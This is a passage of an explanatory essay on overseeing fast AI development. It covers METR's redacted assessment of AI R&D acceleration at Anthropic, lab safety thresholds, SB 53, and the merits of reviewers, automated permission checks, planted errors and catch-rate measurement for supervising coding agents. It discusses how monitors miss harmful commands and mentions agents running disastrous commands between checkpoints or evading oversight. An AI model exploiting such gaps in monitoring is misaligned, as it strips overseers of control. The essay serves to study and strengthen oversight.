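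The pace matters for oversight because people need time to examine what a model has done before it helps build the next one. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work, so much that people might struggle to understand and control those processes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

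From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave unusual access to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

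METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates are for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

| What METR estimated | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace compared with the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
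| Growth in Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times in the main analysis; 1.1 to 2.9 across other methods |
| The same growth when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A subjective guess, which METR calls substantially uncertain |

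Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been redacted. METR says this leaves readers relying on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

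Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A description of what speeds up AI research could help competitors speed up their own, and if faster progress is dangerous, publishing it could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders who can't see the redacted material can't tell how much each motive contributed.

METR is only partly independent of the companies it evaluates. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic can't fire METR's staff or cut their pay, but it can decline to invite them back, and METR has little to evaluate without an invitation.

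Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee.

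European data protection law already makes this distinction. In a 2025 case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that cites trade secrets to refuse a person's request for information must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides what the person may see. The same arrangement could be used for Anthropic's research data, although the ruling doesn't cover it.

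### The August report and the threshold

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private reports. According to Brinsa, Anthropic stated in its public report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

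The public wording, though not false, gave readers a firm answer when the odds were close to even. The plausible range runs from well below 2 to well above it, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 matters only because the policy sets its threshold at 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In a November comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that the threshold had probably been crossed by then.

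METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the sample, the questions and the framing made the survey weak evidence about the overall risk.

The terms of these reviews have varied. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact any part of the review of another section of the August report, on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. A company may still influence a review without using its veto, because the reviewers know it could block publication.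 For the November assessment, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In documentation dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

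Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold met based on a forecast, since it could have waited for more results. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that acts only on observed acceleration will act late. But the public can't assess the forecast. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects, and forecasts for future models were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment.

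Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. If there was none, the main disclosure came in a document for investors, whom a company can't lawfully mislead about material risks.

Meeting the threshold does not stop the research. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from employees and AI systems, and test its models more systematically for misalignment. It also plans further risk reports with external review. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

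### Where other laboratories draw the line

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version set two levels for AI that improves AI. The higher level required more advanced capabilities than Anthropic's threshold but had a more drastic consequence.

| Policy | What crosses the line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, substantially because of AI | More monitoring, security work and reporting |
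| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

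A doubling of the pace would not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level. The speed test for that level also requires the acceleration to last for several months, by which time several new generations of models might exist. The other test, the existence of a superhuman research agent, is meant to give an earlier warning.

OpenAI assigned an internal Safety Advisory Group to advise on whether the safeguards were sufficient. The company's leadership made the decision, and a committee of the board could overturn it. The framework also allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. A clause like this limits how much a cautious company can lose to a reckless one, but it also lets the least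 careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

Google DeepMind extended its own framework to internal use in September 2025. If a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research, the company reviews the case for its safety before using it internally on a large scale, as well as before releasing it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in an outside assessment, a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That is a better result for readers than the November assessment, although the questions were different and may have involved fewer trade secrets.

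### What SB 53 requires for internal use

Laws on AI often exempt a company's internal work. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally exempts research, testing and development on a system before it reaches the market or goes into service. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is an exception. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

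Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.

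SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety standards they have published, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't set its own standard or require an outside evaluator. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether "less than two" would count as misleading if the company's private estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure plausible.

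This law is stricter than the AI Act in one respect. If a company's framework promises that a team will review each model before wide internal use, and the head of research skips the review to save a week, the company has broken the law. But the company wrote that promise itself, and could have promised only to "consider appropriate review", which a five-minute meeting might satisfy. The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size, so the law's protection for employees who report serious dangers may do more to expose skipped checks.

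### Who should write the rules?

A good argument for letting companies write their own policies, at least at first, is that they know far more about their models than anyone else. METR needed eleven weeks and the help of Anthropic's researchers to understand the internal data, and even those researchers didn't agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. A legislator choosing a threshold from outside would have had much less information.

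Companies can also revise a policy in months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the human-oversight duties will not apply until more than three years later. By then, people will have been supervising coding agents for years, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover most of that work.

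Companies' own policies have also led to some unflattering disclosures. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's August report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. If nobody had decided to leave the filters off, the lapse was a missed error and not self-exemption. Either way, outsiders learned of it because the company had a policy of reporting on itself.

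But revising quickly helps only if the company revises in the right direction, and it has reasons not to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's first filing as saying that its business depends on using AI to accelerate AI research, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. The threshold therefore concerns an activity that Anthropic believes it needs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, but on Mowshowitz's reading, the company will not do so alone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company's public mission in view, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

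Pressure for speed also affects governments, as the postponement of the AI Act's duties shows. Chan and Huamani report that the US administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. According to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee may ask whether companies should decide for themselves when a model needs independent testing.

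The companies' knowledge is a much better reason to let them draft the tests and supply the evidence than to let them judge whether they have passed. Similarly, a programmer's skill doesn't make the programmer a good judge of which checks to skip. A regulator could let the company draft the tests and still choose the evaluator, decide what the evaluator may see, and read the unredacted report.

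## Oversight arrangements for people who want speed, and how well they work

Letting a company draft its own tests while a regulator chooses the evaluator uses the company's knowledge without letting it excuse itself. Software teams can divide up their checks in a similar way, and hospitals and airports have tried several versions. Three questions help to judge whether an arrangement will hold up when people are in a hurry:

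1. Can the overseer switch it off alone?
2. Does it still work when someone does it in haste?
3. Does anyone find out when it fails?

No common arrangement does well on all three. Planted errors come closest, but they only test and improve a check that somebody still has to do.

| Arrangement | Can the overseer switch it off alone? | Does it work in haste? | Does failure show? |
|---|---|---|---|
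| Second reviewer | Only if they administer the system | Poorly, if the reviewer has seen the first verdict | Rarely |
| Waivers from outside | No | Yes, unless the person granting them rushes too | Yes, if someone reads the log |
| Fewer, weightier checks | Often | Better than many small ones | Rarely |
| Automated check that refers hard cases | Often, unless an employer prevents it | Yes, until a case reaches a person | Only if someone tests it |
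| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Not if the software enforces it | No, because any answer will do | Partly |
| Planted errors | Not if someone else plants them | Haste lowers the score | Yes |
| Accountability for results | No | Only if the threat slows people down | After the harm |
| Rotation and volume limits | Depends on who sets them | They remove one cause of haste | Rarely |

### A reviewer who is not the requester

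GitHub doesn't let people approve changes they asked Copilot to make, so skipping the check takes two people, and the second may have nothing to gain from a quick approval. But an administrator may be able to loosen such rules, and on a small project the administrator may be the person who asked Copilot for the work. By default, a person must also approve the automated workflows that test Copilot's changes, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators drop this step to work faster, "despite the risks".

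Hospitals have long had a second person check medicines. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reported on 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Nurses fully double-checked 93.5% of them, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the rest, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

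The required checks took 6.4 minutes on average and were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). That interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, and 36 independent checks are too few to judge how well independent checking works. The evidence is clearer that the hospital got high compliance with a weaker check than the one it wanted.

According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, the second nurse should compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. Similarly, a code reviewer could read the original request and the changed code before the agent's summary or anyone else's comments.

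A second reviewer can also lower each person's effort. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what or when a partner seems very reliable. To test it, Cymek (2024) had people search 320 images for a rare target, alone or in pairs working one after the other (*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*).

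When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, neither partner searched less than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, and solo inspectors found 40%. In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for solo inspectors, though the difference from solo inspectors wasn't significant. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in the final part of the experiment, so a second person helped even when the two checks weren't independent.

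These participants had only one task. Cymek describes an earlier simulation of a chemical plant in which people had to cross-check an automated system. Members of two-person teams each checked so much less than a person working alone that the team checked no more in total. A programmer who reviews a colleague's agent between other jobs may be closer to the situation in that simulation.

### Waivers from outside the chain of command

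Some people will have good reasons to skip a check, and an authorised exception lets them. If the exception is logged with an end date, the check resumes unless somebody decides to extend the exception. The permission to use ChatGPT at CISA doesn't qualify as an authorised exception if, as reported, it came from the acting director's own agency.

Nobody seems to have measured whether waivers of this kind lead to less harm. There is better evidence of what can happen when a check lapses and nobody has to decide whether to restore it. At American airports, X-ray machines test screeners by inserting false images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags. Grover (2016), in *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness*, told the Senate that this function had been off for an extended period on some new machines because of software problems. The Transportation Security Administration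 (TSA) had no process for checking whether every airport regularly submitted its results. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of airports submitted none, though some may have run the tests without reporting them.

This can happen without anyone wanting an exemption. With an end date, someone would have had to decide whether the tests should stay off.

Getting a waiver takes time, which is tolerable if one decision covers a class of actions for a month. Waivers fail when the person granting them stops reading the requests. An office that approves 99 requests in 100 may be receiving mostly good ones or approving them by reflex, and programmers' approval rates are ambiguous in the same way. It would help if people recorded what would have changed their decision, as Lumbroso proposes. For example, an approver might record that a programmer may skip prompts because the agent works on a disposable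 copy, and that they would have refused if the agent could reach the live database. An auditor could then check whether the agent can reach it now.

### Fewer checks at weightier points

An overseer who spends eight seconds on each of 200 requests spends about 27 minutes in total. In the same time, they could spend more than five minutes on each of five decisions, such as approving a plan, letting the agent use the network, or releasing the finished code. Frequent checks are common. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 86 deployed systems found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

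Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so people do object at some of these points. Some support also comes from medicine. Nurses in a hospital studied by Westbrook and colleagues chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it, and those doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may have picked the doses where a second look would help, but they may also have chosen to check when they had more time or were being more careful anyway.

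*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, reports that checking the preparation of only high-risk drugs detected errors more effectively than checking the preparation of all drugs. Hospitals chose their own policies, so the survey doesn't prove that selective checking works better. But the Institute for Safe Medication Practices also recommends selective checks, so that checking doesn't become a ritual.

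People don't always choose to check selectively. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These opinions came from four small workshops, and the researchers' conclusions aren't based on how many grading errors each approach caught.

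A substantial checkpoint can also give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes another experiment, in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

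The main weakness of this arrangement is that an agent with a good plan can still run a disastrous command between checkpoints. It therefore works best with limits that work without anyone's attention. For example, an employer could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't reach customers' data. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. This also slows people down, but once per capability instead of once per command.

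### Automated checks that refer hard cases to a person

An automated check can examine every action without getting tired, so a person sees only the ones it can't settle. When the check in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual prompts. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May had included at least one block. People may pay more attention to prompts that appear only when something looks wrong than to prompts that appear all day.

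Haste affects the machine much less than the person. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, the automated check did as well late in a session as early on. But its miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| What the check had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| Cases from real use, as Anthropic reported in spring 2026 | 17% |
| Dangerous commands in the study with testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before and after Anthropic strengthened the check | 12%, then 7% |

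*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested the check on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the target or the possible extent of the damage was unclear. It found a miss rate well above 17%, largely because the check did not cover some edits to files. The tasks were deliberately hard, and Anthropic has changed the check since the spring. Still, users often give similarly unclear instructions, such as "clean up old branches".

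How many cases people must review depends on whether the system can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases from one system and 29.6% from the other.

If too many cases arrive at once, the reviewer faces the same problem as a programmer who gets endless prompts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a surge of flagged actions could make reviewing and fixing problems take much longer. An organisation can hire more reviewers or make the agent wait, but either way it loses some of the speed it wanted.

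People may also look less carefully at what the machine has passed. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had marked nearly all the defects correctly. Late in the experiment, the robot missed five defects. People working after it found an average of 3.3 of these, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups moved their viewing window over almost the whole board, so a record of where they had looked would not have revealed the difference.

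Users can usually leave auto mode whenever they like. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending passwords outside the organisation, so for those users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Software can make people record their own answer before they see an AI's, to stop the AI's answer from influencing their judgement. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this along with two other designs, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that showed it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the same conflict between satisfying users and protecting oversight, and a company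 that sells AI tools has an obvious reason to put satisfaction first.

Later evidence suggests that deciding first isn't enough when people know little about the subject. In Recchia and colleagues' GPT-4 study, everyone made an estimate before consulting the model. Reading arguments for both answers still helped them when the model was wrong, so estimating first had not removed all of their overreliance. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't.

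The method therefore suits a recruiter or a radiologist, who can form a view unaided, but it works poorly for permission prompts. A programmer could write down what a command should change before reading the agent's description, but nobody will do that 200 times a day. A hurried person can also type anything to get past the screen. If the software records people's answers from before and after they see the AI's, an employer may notice that someone's first answers are no better than guesses, or that they always switch to the AI's.

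### Planted errors

Airport screeners see real weapons so rarely that they get little practice and almost no feedback, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Scanner software therefore adds a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, tells the screener afterwards that it was a test, and records whether the screener found it. A TSA screener who finds less than a required share of these weapons in a month has to take remedial training.

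Planted targets seem to improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained one. When the researchers added 50 test images with feedback, students found more of the targets in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms. They also searched about 8% longer before deciding that an image had no target.

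When there were two kinds of target, people mostly got better at finding the kind that the researchers planted often. So if an employer plants only commands that delete files, programmers may get better at spotting deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password. Becker and colleagues also found that the improvement came mainly from people expecting more targets, and not from feedback alone.

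Planted errors must be harmless, as they were in Anthropic's study. They also take up working time, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance that an employer could reuse in performance reviews. People may then learn to pass the test instead of overseeing the AI.

### Measuring a catch rate

Suppose an employer plants 50 harmful commands among a team's permission prompts over three months, and the team refuses 40. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the agents attempt 100 equally noticeable harmful commands in a year, the best estimate is that 20 will get through, but anything from 11 to 33 would be consistent with the test. Planting 200 commands and catching 160 would narrow the interval to between 74% and 85%.

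The average catch rate can hide a serious weakness against one kind of command. Suppose 30 of the 50 planted commands deleted files and the team caught them all, while the other 20 leaked data and the team caught only half. The catch rate for leaks is 50%, with an interval from 30% to 70%. If most of the real danger comes from leaks, the 80% average greatly overstates how well the team protects against it. The employer also needs to count how many harmless commands the team refused.

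Employers can test automated checks in the same way, but the results depend heavily on which errors they plant. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, while all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. Nobody knows whether real papers contain a similar mix of errors, and the study didn't count false alarms.

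A catch rate is still more informative than a record of whether people followed the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff identified or avoided a median of six out of eight planted errors and hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. An audit of the steps alone would have greatly understated how well they caught errors. At the hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied, by contrast, compliance was good but had little apparent benefit.

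Overseers who know a test is running may do better than usual for several reasons:

- **They expect to be judged.** Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall.
- **They expect more errors.** Someone who knows about the 50 planted commands has a reason to read prompts that would normally all be harmless.
- **They may recognise the test.** In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests at 40 airports, with people posing as passengers carrying prohibited items. According to Grover, screeners did worse than in earlier tests by local TSA staff. Screeners may have recognised the local testers or had a warning, though the testimony doesn't establish the cause.

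This matters most when a test is brief. A team that scores 80% in an announced week may catch far fewer errors the week after. If errors are planted indefinitely and at unpredictable times, the extra care becomes part of normal work, and the score is a better measure of that work. An employer should therefore tell people that errors will be planted, which is also fairer, but not when. Neither the team's members nor its manager should plant the errors, because an easy test would make them look better.

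### Accountability for results

Holding overseers accountable for what they miss should give them a reason to look, as it does in the review-effort model. Cymek's experiment offers weak support for this. Inspectors who went first, and whose marks a partner would then see, spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 seconds for people working alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

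Accountability works badly for rare disasters because a careless overseer usually avoids them. Suppose one command in 100,000 is harmful, and a programmer approves 200 a day without reading them for 250 working days. The programmer has a 61% chance of getting through the year without an accident, and a careful colleague might have one through bad luck. Judging people by accidents would often reward the wrong person, and fear of blame might lead people to hide near misses.

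Yin and colleagues propose rewarding people for catching planted errors, which avoids this problem. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing targets that reward volume. A manager who praises a programmer for shipping the most code, then blames them for not reading each command, is asking for both output and careful review but rewarding only output.

### Rotation and limits on volume

Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that reviewers should hand over to someone else before then. Cymek's participants also changed with time. In the first experiment, they sped up from 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter to 6.9 in the last, within about an hour. They found about as many targets as before, although detection changed significantly over time in the second experiment. People may work faster partly because they are more skilled,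 so speed alone doesn't show when a reviewer needs a break.

A limit on volume lets people see in advance how much time careful review will take. In the review-effort example, the best review time was 2 minutes 18 seconds per action. At that rate, 40 requests would take about an hour and a half. If the agent makes 200, someone has to decide whether the other 160 wait, go to another reviewer, or go to an automated check. Without that decision, the programmer will probably write a broad standing rule to stay under the limit.

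The drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer has to learn what the agent is doing and may approve things while catching up. Rotation is also easier to arrange in a control room, where shifts are normal, than for a programmer working alone. No study seems to have directly tested whether either measure raises the catch rate of people who supervise coding agents.

### Do new checks create new exemptions?

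One objection to adding checks is that each one takes time, and people who are short of time look for ways round them. There is some evidence for this. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were getting tired of prompts, which was pushing them towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

A stricter check can leave a team less protected. Suppose 10% of programmers bypass the prompts and the rest catch half of the harmful commands, so the team catches 45%. A new rule raises the catch rate to 55% among those who follow it, but annoys enough people that 20% now bypass it. The team then catches 44%, and everyone who follows the rule loses time.

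But this argument justifies counting bypasses and removing weak checks, not refusing every new check. The double-checks in the children's hospital took 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If further research confirmed that they prevented few errors, the hospital could drop most of them and use part of the time saved for truly independent checks of the most dangerous drugs, which might make patients safer.

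It also matters whose time a check takes. An automated check takes very little of the programmer's time, and dealing with a planted error takes a few seconds. A second reviewer makes the requester wait, which can still lead to pressure for exemptions, but the requester can't end the wait alone.

### Is anyone still overseeing the AI?

Humans can still oversee an agent when software reviews its actions, despite the opposite objection that this removes the human. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight allows for technical support, and people needn't oversee one action at a time. They can decide what the automated check must block, review its mistakes across thousands of sessions, and change or withdraw it.

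Automated checking counts as human oversight only if a particular person has the job, the time and the authority to review the results. An organisation that turns on an automated check and never looks at the results has delegated oversight to the software. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a test that would help to tell these situations apart. A company would plant flaws, such as a hidden way into its code, across all the work its AI agents do, and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. To find out what the people add, it would have to include flaws that the monitors miss.

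People who never practise reviewing commands are also poorly prepared to take over from an automated check. An employer could have some of its programmers review a sample of commands each month without seeing the check's results, which would maintain their skill and show where their decisions differ from the check's. A freelancer is unlikely to do this. If they also never look at what the check has blocked or allowed, most of the human oversight of their agent is left to the company that sells it.
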